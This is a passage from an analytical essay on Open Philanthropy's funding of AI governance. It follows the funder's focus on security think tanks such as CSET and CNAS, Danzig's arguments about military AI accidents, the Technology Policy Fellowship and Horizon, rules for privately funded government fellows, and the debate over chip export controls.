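Agreement may also have been too high a standard. In the same essay, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy did not need expert consensus before putting large amounts of time and money into a goal, although he took the lack of consensus as a sign that the questions were hard. By the arithmetic in his footnote, a funder that practises hits-based giving should be fairly relaxed about goals that might not matter much, which are a different problem from goals that might do harm.

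## Why security institutions were chosen

The case for capacity-building explains why Open Philanthropy funded people before policies, but not why so many of those people advised military and intelligence officials. Of the 22 grants on Muehlhauser's 2020 list for Open Philanthropy that were almost purely for governance, at least nine went to organisations that work mainly on defence and security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received four, and CSET, RAND, WestExec, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and a security center at Stanford received one each. The Wilson Center, which works on foreign policy, received three more.

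Only two of the nine grants came before 2019, and both were small and supported Danzig's work, so the move into security really began with CSET. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for it at the time, and Muehlhauser gave another in 2021. Other reasons seem likely, but they are inferences from whom the organisation funded and how it described those grantees.

### The stated reasons

Open Philanthropy's main stated reason for the CSET grant was that security officials were preoccupied with technological superiority, meaning better technology than any rival has. Superiority does not prevent accidents or emergent effects, which are harms that come from how many systems and people interact. Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, where a country attacks because it expects its weapons to be useless if it waits. It believed that pursuing superiority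 single-mindedly could make these dangers much worse.

On this reasoning, security officials needed the advice most because they were the most likely to rush an untested weapon into service to stay ahead of China. A consumer regulator might also misunderstand AI, but was unlikely to make that mistake.

Open Philanthropy also believed that Washington wanted advice about AI and that Matheny's team had credibility there. Neither reason explains the focus on security as clearly. Muehlhauser had described demand for advice on AI policy in general, without saying that it came from the Pentagon. The evidence on how many people then cared about the security side is mixed. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, recalled in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the combination of China, emerging technology and national security was not front-page news when CSET began. But officials can want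 advice on a subject that newspapers ignore, and Open Philanthropy liked neglected subjects.

Matheny's credibility explains why he was a good person to run a security center, but not why the center should be about security. If the best available founder had come from a consumer protection agency, Open Philanthropy might have funded a very different institution. It had chosen some of its causes partly based on where it could find the right person, and it may have chosen security the same way.

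Muehlhauser gave another reason in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* by guessing who would make the most important decisions in an AI crunch time. He put technology and national security policymakers first, mainly those in the United States and China. He thought Britain, the European Union, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan might also matter, the last three because they have key parts of the semiconductor supply chain. He then listed technology companies with very large computing resources, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and perhaps a few chip companies, such as TSMC and ASML.

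Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that he would not argue for these guesses. In another, he warned that people might make many of the most important decisions before the crunch began. The forecast is weak evidence of why Open Philanthropy funded CSET, since he published it two years later and in his own name. If the forecast is right, it supports funding advice for Google and TSMC as well as for the Pentagon.

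### Danzig's argument

Open Philanthropy took its view of technological superiority from Danzig, the former Navy Secretary. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted that the American military had good reasons to want the best technology, but criticized its leaders for treating superiority and security as the same thing.

New military technologies are complex and hard to understand, and they interact with one another. Danzig thought the most reasonable expectation was that they would produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and that the United States would several times lose control of something it had made. The usual argument for superiority is deterrence, but deterrence only works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it cannot prevent a software fault.

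Superiority also tends not to last. Other countries soon copy or steal a new technology, and they may have lower safety standards and less money to meet them. Each American advance can therefore lead to more dangerous systems around the world, which can interact in more ways. Danzig compared this to loading more bullets into more revolvers "held to the head of humanity", in a passage that Inside Philanthropy quoted.

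Some invented numbers show why he thought good engineering at home was not enough. Suppose that ten countries each run a system with a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

If the United States makes its own system perfectly safe, the other nine still leave a risk of

1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 8.6%.

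An escaped pathogen or computer virus can cross borders, so Americans would still face most of the danger.

Danzig was concerned with several ways things could go wrong, which Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) illustrated with cases from his work and other sources. The simplest is an accident. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer in an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as an enemy. The operator did not override it in time, and both crew members died.

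Danzig's example of an emergent effect was the start of the First World War. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation let the great powers assemble huge armies quickly, which put pressure on each to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The plans were too complicated for anyone to alter in time, even though no machine had broken down.

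Countries can also misunderstand one another, for example when a foreign intelligence service mistakes a defensive research programme for preparations to attack. And an enemy can sabotage an AI system by corrupting the data it learns from.

The Pentagon's standard reassurance was that a human would always make the final decision to use force. Danzig thought this helped little and would help less over time. A ship's captain sees the enemy through radar and software, so if the software is wrong, the captain has no independent way to check it. Military systems are also harder to test than driverless cars, which can practise on the roads they will use, because an army cannot rehearse against tactics its enemy has not yet revealed.

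Danzig wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He also wanted engineers to design systems that fail less destructively and recover quickly, because adding safeguards later is very expensive and may be impossible. His last recommendation, which he considered the most demanding, was that the United States work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties. He told Breaking Defense that nuclear arms control had been laborious and imperfect but had made the world safer. There are nine nuclear powers, though many experts in the 1960s expected dozens.

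Danzig made a good case that superiority carries hidden risks, but he did not show that they outweigh the benefits, and he conceded that nobody can reliably estimate them. A general could accept his whole argument and still think that losing a war to China would be worse than a few accidents.

Later research supports his concern, though it points to a more routine remedy. *Machine Failing* (2024) linked military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. It also cited several Cold War nuclear near misses caused by accidents with computerised warning systems. If bad purchasing causes many accidents, officials can prevent some of them by improving it, without settling any argument about superiority.

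Danzig's report also included a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting a new research programme. Some questions covered how long a rival country or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it. Others covered how foreign intelligence might misread the programme, and whether researchers could develop defences first. The checklist is some of the best evidence that an official could build Danzig's concerns into ordinary procedure.

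But the report was not independent confirmation of what Open Philanthropy already believed. Open Philanthropy had paid for the report, which contained Matheny's checklist, and then cited it as a reason to fund a center under Matheny. Danzig did have a draft before the grant, so he did not invent his argument to please a donor.

### The Nunn–Lugar story

The Nunn–Lugar Act, the example that opened Muehlhauser's 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, also came from national security. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 tonnes of the material used to make them. More than a million people worked at its nuclear facilities, many of them under severe financial pressure. Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, pointed out that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing.

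Two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the problem. Ash Carter, later a defence secretary, and several co-authors wrote its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. Shortly before they published it, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect". He and Lugar brought in other senators and built a consensus within about a month.

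Carter stayed after the briefing to draft the law with three of the senators' aides. It provided hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific help to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

It is less clear how much of this the foundations caused. By Carter's own account, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The report may have improved the law or sped up its passage, but the senators might well have passed something without it.

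Muehlhauser used the comparison only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. He warned readers not to infer that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. He also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective.

The story only partly supports Open Philanthropy's approach. Carter could act quickly because he and his colleagues already had the necessary expertise when the crisis came, which is a good argument for training people early. But the two foundations had paid for work on a specific problem, and Carter helped write a specific law. Hardly anyone in Washington thought that securing stray warheads might do more harm than good, whereas Open Philanthropy was not that sure about any AI policy.

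### Reasons it did not spell out

Bipartisan support probably counted in favour of security. CSET promised nonpartisan advice, and Nunn later stressed how much he had needed Lugar's influence with Republicans. An adviser expected to be useful in ten or fifteen years has to survive several changes of government, so a subject both parties care about is attractive. There is little direct evidence for this, though, and CSET's promise is weak evidence because most Washington think tanks describe themselves as nonpartisan.

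Open Philanthropy may also have wanted to reach people who took part in secret discussions. When Danzig launched his report in June 2018, CNAS put him on a panel with a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from IARPA and DARPA. An Oxford philosopher would have found it much harder to assemble that panel. Open Philanthropy also praised Matheny's "national security qualifications".

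People who know the most about secret programmes are often the least free to discuss them. Matheny (2017) told an audience of effective altruists that he had no slides because they were harder to get through government review. CSET avoided much of this problem by working largely from public data, so its access to secrets can't have been the main attraction. It probably mattered more that some of its readers would be present when officials discussed classified plans.

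Another possible reason is that defence officials already plan for disasters that have never happened, and don't need persuading to budget for an unlikely nuclear war. Muehlhauser used a nuclear example to explain how fairly limited AI could have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In his example, the United States and Russia automate key parts of nuclear command and control, and a failure might then start an unintended war. He hoped this was very unlikely.

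Danzig's report complicates this last inference. He thought security officials prepared too much for hostile acts and too little for errors. They were used to thinking about rare disasters, but mostly ones caused by an enemy. Open Philanthropy would have had to persuade them to think the same way about disasters their own equipment could cause.

### Where else the money could have gone

Open Philanthropy did not publish a comparison of the venues it could have funded. Its grant list shows which kinds it had funded by 2020, but the last column below is a judgment about what each kind could not easily provide.

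| Venue | AI governance funding by 2020 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory agencies | None listed | General authority over AI |
| Technology-policy groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation | Influence with defence officials |
| Civil-rights organisations | None listed, apart from the same digital-rights group | A focus on accidents and arms races |
| Academic centers | Oxford, Yale, UCLA, MIT and others | Regular contact with officials |
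| Companies | OpenAI, then a nonprofit | Independence from AI developers |
| International bodies | World Economic Forum | Power over the leading countries |

Regulatory agencies were the least natural choice for a funder that feared early regulation. A private foundation also can't simply set up a new office inside the government. It can train people who later work there, but those people serve whichever officials are in charge.

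Open Philanthropy tested a different audience early on with a grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* lists $199,000 for preliminary work led by Peter Eckersley, who was chosen for his background in technology policy and advocacy. CSET's first grant was about 276 times as large.

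Other donors were already interested in the social effects of AI. The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others started a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance in January 2017, according to Granted AI, a grants directory. The fund's first round concentrated on media, criminal justice and driverless cars, and supported work at Harvard and MIT. A funder looking for neglected subjects therefore had reason to look elsewhere.

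Universities let researchers spend years on a difficult question, and Open Philanthropy kept funding them. But a professor usually gains more from a journal article than from a two-page memo that an official needs by Friday. CSET tried to combine a university's independence with the habits of a government office.

An AI company could offer earlier knowledge of the technology and direct influence on how developers used it. The grant that gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board was $30 million, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But officials would have had good reason to discount advice on AI rules from an organisation that built AI.

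International bodies had the opposite problem. They might look impartial, but they could not make the United States or China do anything. People in effective altruism were discussing the choice between national and international institutions at the time. Leung and Baum (2018) held a workshop, *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, on what to expect from powerful national governments and from organisations such as the United Nations. If AI developed quickly, national governments were likely to act first, which was a reason to choose Washington.

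Washington's security institutions were not necessarily enough, because many decisions about AI belong to labour ministries, courts and competition authorities. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, introduced CSET's work partly by comparing AI to electricity, which changed factories, homes and medicine as well as warfare. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article in a security journal, argued that AI's uses outside the military might bring the larger national advantages in the long run.

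Civil-rights organisations could have offered voting members and experience of winning laws that powerful companies opposed. Those strengths would have been most useful once Open Philanthropy had a policy to support. Because it had none, it valued access to officials more than public support, and its network ended up better at advising than at campaigning.

### Could the audience change the adviser?

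Critics of this choice argue that a security institution may adopt the outlook it was meant to correct. Suppose an analyst wants the Pentagon to test its AI more carefully. Officials pay little attention until she explains that unreliable weapons would help China win. They fund the testing, but the point they remember is that the United States is in a race. Her next proposal starts from that premise, and her think tank hires people who find it natural to talk that way.

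Washington does reward this language. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that if you "attach the word China to anything" you can get it done. An adviser who mentions China in every memo may gain influence but also strengthen the attitude that worried her, even if her own views never change.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks in this network of pushing "a hawkish anti-China agenda". Its main evidence was that people from CSET had called for export controls on chips and later held senior White House posts when the Biden administration introduced such controls. That is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that CSET changed their views, since they may have favoured the controls before working there.

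During the Cold War, the United States developed methods for deciding how much risk a dangerous system may pose, even while it was in a real nuclear arms race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people now use a supposed AI race with China to justify "the jettisoning of these time-tested frameworks". If so, talk of a race both distracts officials from safety and gives them a reason to lower their standards.

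The 2026 article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, names CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about an AI race. It also argues that Chinese policy is mostly about using AI throughout the economy rather than winning a race to superhuman AI. One of the article's collaborators, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it might come true if enough people believe it.

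Danzig's later advice gives the critics more evidence. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025 when he was on RAND's board, he complained that the Pentagon knew about AI but needed "to get out of bed" and adopt it much faster, especially for cyber defence and attack. He argued that a country that moved first could protect its own systems, or hide weaknesses in an opponent's software to deter an attack. He called this advantage significant but perishable.

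An advantage that soon expires can create the pressure to act first that Open Philanthropy worried about in 2019. Still, Danzig had never opposed superiority, and repairing your own software before an enemy attacks it threatens nobody. He also wanted senior officers to understand AI better, which should help them avoid accidents. His emphasis had changed, but he was a former Navy Secretary, so he is a poor example of an outsider converted by the security world.

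### The reply

Defenders of the choice can answer that officials would have seen AI as a contest anyway, and that advisers could correct them only if they were present. The dates support this, because American fears of losing an AI race came before CSET opened in 2019. Transformer traces those fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American companies could let Chinese ones get ahead.

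Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made a similar argument about armed forces in an early 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He imagined the United States and China one day building swarms of autonomous drones for the South China Sea. He argued that if safety researchers had always treated the military as an enemy, it might ignore them when their advice mattered most. He accepted that talking to the military could give it dangerous information.

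Some of the people and institutions Open Philanthropy funded argued against the race story. Toner and Elsa Kania, another China analyst, discussed its problems in Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. Muehlhauser's list of work that Open Philanthropy found helpful includes writing on managing competition so that it does not cause catastrophic accidents. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a grant to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways to prevent military AI from causing miscalculation and conflict.

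That grant was for $101,187, less than 0.2% of what CSET received at its launch. The comparison shows how little went to direct contact with the other side, though it isn't entirely fair because CSET could also warn against arms races. A podcast from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk was also unlikely to reach many Pentagon officials who hadn't already heard the argument.

Other evidence suggests that the network's advice still included safety. In ChinaTalk's *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, Matheny recommended technologies that favour defence and building in safety from the start, much as his IARPA checklist had. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argued that military spending on AI was far too small to justify talk of an arms race. The Nunn–Lugar programme is an older example of security officials paying to make an adversary's weapons safer, though that adversary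 was collapsing rather than rising.

A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation made the reverse complaint, that effective altruists' approach "would leave America weaker and China stronger". Criticism from both directions suggests that the network had not simply adopted the views of people who want to build AI as fast as possible, though it does not prove that the advice was balanced.

The critics have a weak case for saying that CSET created the idea of an AI race, but a stronger one for saying that Open Philanthropy paid for access without checking which parts of its message officials accepted. Officials could easily take the advice that fitted what they already believed, such as how to stay ahead of China, and ignore Danzig's proposals for working with opponents. Good Ventures lists a later Open Philanthropy grant of $8,324,325 to CNAS for AI policy, so the funder did not lose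 confidence in this kind of institution.

A researcher could test the two explanations by reading what CSET, CNAS and RAND published each year and separating the recommendations that would make sense even if China had no AI, such as better testing and accident reporting, from those that would make sense only against a rival. If the institutions absorbed their audience's outlook, the first group should shrink as their staff gain access. A harder test is whether the staff ever recommended giving up an American advantage to make everyone safer.

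Published reports would not be enough, because authors adapt their language to their readers. It would help to know what CSET's staff believed about China before they joined. If they were already hawkish, the institution did not change them, and more of the responsibility lies with the people who hired and funded them. Memos from their time in government could show whether they asked for narrower or broader measures than their colleagues. The memos could also show whether officials who heard Danzig's argument then changed how they planned for accidents. The public cannot request the Biden White House's records until January 2030, and classified papers will probably take longer.

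## 2020–2023: scholarships, fellowships and government posts

Open Philanthropy wanted informed people on officials' own staffs, as well as in think tanks that could brief those officials. It paid for placements, which were funded or assisted posts in government, Congress or a think tank for people starting or changing a policy career. The Biden administration also hired people from CSET without a placement scheme.

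### Scholarships

Open Philanthropy gave its most flexible support to students. Its AI policy scholarships offered "flexible support" to people who wanted to pursue or explore a career in the field, according to the description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*. Muehlhauser investigated the awards, and the program was running by September 2020, when Open Philanthropy got $700 back. It had also offered money to applicants who didn't yet know whether their preferred graduate school would admit them.

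Funding students suited a funder with no policy to promote, because students can easily change direction. But it was slow, since someone who began a two-year master's degree in 2020 would probably have spent several more years in junior jobs before advising anyone important.

Fellowships get people into offices faster than scholarships do. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)*, and added $239,061 in 2022. By then it had also started a larger programme of its own.

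### The Technology Policy Fellowship

Open Philanthropy opened applications for its Technology Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2021. According to the EA Forum announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the program aimed to enlarge the community of people working where American policy met the funder's "longtermism-motivated work", especially on AI and biosecurity.

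Fellows could work in an executive branch office, a congressional office or a think tank. For the second round, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* asked most applicants for several years' experience and demonstrated expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology. Recent graduates could apply for junior posts at think tanks. Applicants didn't need policy experience, but they had to be US citizens, permanent residents or, for some think tank posts, recent graduates on student visas.

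Successful applicants for placements at think tanks and agencies trained for roughly seven to ten hours a week over ten weeks and could keep their jobs. They studied how government institutions work and how to write for officials. They then had two months to find a host, while the programme introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews. Those going to Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation, then had another three weeks to find an office.

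The standard stipend was $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows. Fellows also got $15,000 a year towards health care, and up to $6,000 for moving and professional development. The host got a full-time specialist without paying their salary.

All 15 members of the first cohort found hosts. Open Philanthropy put the cost at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including training and other expenses. It paid the fellows directly and made grants to some of the hosts.

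| Kind of host | Fellows | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 10 | Brookings (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Health Security (2), CSET, CSIS, Nuclear Threat Initiative, Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Executive branch | 3 | Defense Department, Department of Health and Human Services, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee |

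Only a third of the first fellows went straight into government. The list is less dominated by defence than Open Philanthropy's earlier AI governance grants to institutions, partly because the programme covered biosecurity. The Center for Democracy and Technology works on civil liberties, a field in which Open Philanthropy had funded very little AI work.

### What the programme looked for

The organisers of the Technology Policy Fellowship modelled the experience on two older schemes, TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, they said they would pay close attention to "policy fit", as those schemes did, but were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a small set of technologies.

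In reply to a question, the Technology Policy Fellowship posted a prompt from the application form that asked how the applicant's interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. Another prompt asked applicants to name one specific policy on AI, biosecurity or a related technology that the American government should pursue "today", and to explain why it would do good.

The second question is surprising from a funder that had such trouble answering it. It was probably a test of reasoning, and there is no sign that the organisers preferred any answer. The question about goals matters more for the later controversy because, as with Matheny and CSET, the choice of people could influence policy even if nobody directed their work.

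A foundation worried about pandemics will naturally want to train people who share that worry. Selecting for shared concerns is not improper in itself, but it makes the programme harder to present simply as a supply of technical experts.

### Horizon takes over

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship, had been on the team that launched CSET. While recruiting there in 2019, he met people who knew AI well but had no policy experience. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky and that he could find few programmes to send them to. CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

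Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive donations, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship. After one cycle, it moved to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot said he had run the fellowship independently from the start and that the relationship with Open Philanthropy was "really hands-off".

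Under Open Philanthropy's terms for the second round, a fellow could stay for a second term only if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. This gave the funder a say in whether someone stayed in a government office, though nothing suggests that it refused anyone because of their policy views.

Horizon kept the training, the matching and, at first, the pay. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* lists more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in training or starting work in 2026, its largest cohort. In 2026 it was also recruiting for 2027. Former hosts listed in the institute's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) include the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, so the programme survived a change of party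 in the White House.

Some fellows work outside government before joining it. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, before taking an executive branch post.

Horizon also helps people who are not ready for a fellowship or don't need one. By late 2023 it had reached a few hundred people through campus talks and individual coaching, and had just opened a careers website. Its virtual Career Accelerator runs from September to May. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), the program suits people such as a final-year student who might need a few months of internship funding, or a professional who needs 3 to 12 months of support while moving into AI policy.

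### How well it works

Horizon has a strong record by its own measures. Every fellow has found a placement, and a large majority of alumni stay in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed fellows and people who knew the programme for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It wrote this when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, and reported that everyone who had finished was still in the field. The fellows it interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service.

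These figures are less impressive than they look, because hosts do not have to pay the fellows, and Horizon chooses people who want policy careers and will accept government salaries afterwards. Some of them would have worked in Washington anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Founders Pledge itself thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

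Even a perfect study of careers would not show whether policy had improved. In Zwetsloot's best example from the first year, which was unrelated to AI, a fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Zwetsloot expected many of the other benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people who could answer a policymaker's questions about technology.

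### Who may pay a government worker

A private foundation can pay somebody who works for a senator. The rules for doing so differ between agencies, the House and the Senate.

For agencies, the main law is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows people from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits to work temporarily in a federal agency. The Office of Personnel Management explains the terms in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The agency and the home employer sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by another two. They negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all of the cost or none.

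Under the regulation in the eCFR, a nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide services such as research, education or professional advice to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An agency must certify that the nonprofit meets this requirement. The person must also have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position.

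While at the agency, the person must follow many of the criminal laws that apply to federal employees. One of these laws bars them from taking part in a matter in which they, their family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. A nonprofit that wants safer AI may have no financial interest in an AI rule, so its employee could work on the rule without breaking that law.

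OPM also warns agencies not to use the Act to help people change careers, and not to offer permanent jobs to those on assignment. Horizon exists largely to help people change careers. It can do this within OPM's guidance, since a fellow may enter government by another route or apply for an ordinary job later, but a fellowship under the Act is close to a use that OPM discourages. Outsiders cannot easily check how agencies handle this. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the agencies it reviewed vetted candidates for conflicts of interest, but that OPM lacked complete and accurate data for tracking the programme.

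The House has separate rules for fellows, though press accounts often cite the same Act to explain fellows in Congress. It generally bans private support for official work, whether money or free labour. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no "undue advantage to special interest groups". Offices should not give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may work for the Science Committee, but not on bills that would directly benefit the company.

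The Senate bars fellows from working on issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that provides the money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, quotes this rule in *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* explains that supervisors must also report who pays the fellow and how much.

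Enforcement is weak in both chambers. According to the House manual, its rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees. Stretton told a House committee in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that the House kept no records on fellows. The Senate kept records, but only on paper in a public office. POGO examined 2,014 Senate forms dating back to 1988 and found that about 16% of the fellows' reports did not identify who was paying. Among reports from 2016 to 2018, the share was still about 14%.

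Stretton described one fellowship programme with 87 alumni. A little under half had worked in Senate offices, and 76% of that group had no paperwork on file.

Fellows can also name the wrong payer on a form. One listed AAAS as the source of their salary when the money came from an engineers' association. This is relevant to Horizon because it makes grants to other organisations that run fellowships. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, without giving the purpose. If any of that money went to congressional fellows, a form naming only the organisation that paid them directly would not show the public that Horizon or its donors were involved.

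### From CSET to the chip controls

Several people from CSET were appointed directly to more senior government posts, where they could affect technology policy. Matheny left for the White House in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, became the White House's special adviser on AI. Saif Khan, who had studied the semiconductor supply chain at CSET, joined the National Security Council staff and later advised the Secretary of Commerce.

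Khan's move is the best test of whether this kind of funding changed policy, because he had already published what he thought the government should do. In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, he and Carrick Flynn pointed out that China could not run advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They proposed that the three countries withhold it. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, and the democracies that made them could refuse to sell to particular buyers or for particular uses.

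Three years earlier, Flynn had advised most people to hold off on promoting specific policies. CSET had given him a place to study one problem in detail, and that work led him to a proposal. Capacity-building was supposed to produce proposals this way, though Open Philanthropy had not asked for this one.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment controls were close to what Khan and Flynn had suggested, but the chip controls were broader because they covered the whole country instead of selected buyers and uses. The United States also acted before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to matching rules.

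The case for influence is that a few researchers worked out how to use a bottleneck in the supply chain, some of their colleagues took the relevant jobs, and the government then issued a rule that used the bottleneck. The rule was so technical that their knowledge very likely made a difference to it.

But the policy had other causes. The Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and it had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. An administration with that goal may have hired Khan because it already wanted controls. People from CSET probably affected the design of the rules and perhaps their timing, but the United States would probably have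 restricted China's access to chips without them.

A later claim has a similar problem. In October 2023 Matheny told a meeting at RAND that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The administration was about to extend the 2022 rules to chips that fell just below the original limits. Matheny was in a good position to know what officials had read, but a think tank's president also has reason to tell colleagues that their work mattered. Even if he was right, the analyses could have informed the rules without changing them.

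### Did the controls reduce the risk?

Even if CSET deserves much of the credit, Open Philanthropy could not simply count the controls as a success, because people who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about them.

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced AI needs many chips, so a country with fewer of them will progress more slowly. If American developers are further ahead, they can spend time on safety without being overtaken. The controls also keep chips out of military projects that outsiders can't inspect. And because so few companies make the chips and the machines that make them, governments may one day be able to track who has enough computing power to build a dangerous system.

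All of this depends on what the leading country does with its lead. If American companies race mainly against one another, holding China back may not slow any of them down. Controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, and once it succeeds, the United States can no longer threaten to cut it off. The distrust may also make it harder to reach the kind of agreements with opponents that Danzig wanted.

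The main question is how long the lead lasts and whether anyone uses it for safety. Muehlhauser had left a similar question open about regulation in 2020, but the controls were meant to delay China rather than American developers.

Sullivan's reasoning is also awkward for Open Philanthropy, which had hoped CSET would make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority. If the center's staff helped write the controls, they helped officials pursue superiority more effectively. They may have believed that this kind of superiority made everyone safer, but a reader of the 2019 grant page would not have expected such work to be the clearest example of the center's influence.

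### Politico's investigation

The fellows got little public attention until October 2023, when Politico published Bordelon's investigation. According to Lazzaro's summary of it in Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation with three other senators, each of whom had a funded fellow working on AI or a related subject.

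A fellow who had come directly from OpenAI worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

The critics accused the fellows of serving a funder's agenda by drawing attention to long-term dangers at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. They also argued that this helped AI companies, because Congress might neglect rules that would restrict those companies now. Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic made the second accusation more plausible to outsiders.

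Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy listed the members of its first cohort and their hosts in its grants database, which is more than the House required. But a citizen following an AI bill would have had no reason to look there, and a lobbyist for the same cause would have had to register.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had run the fellowship "as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own legal entity, he said in a statement quoted in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. He also denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

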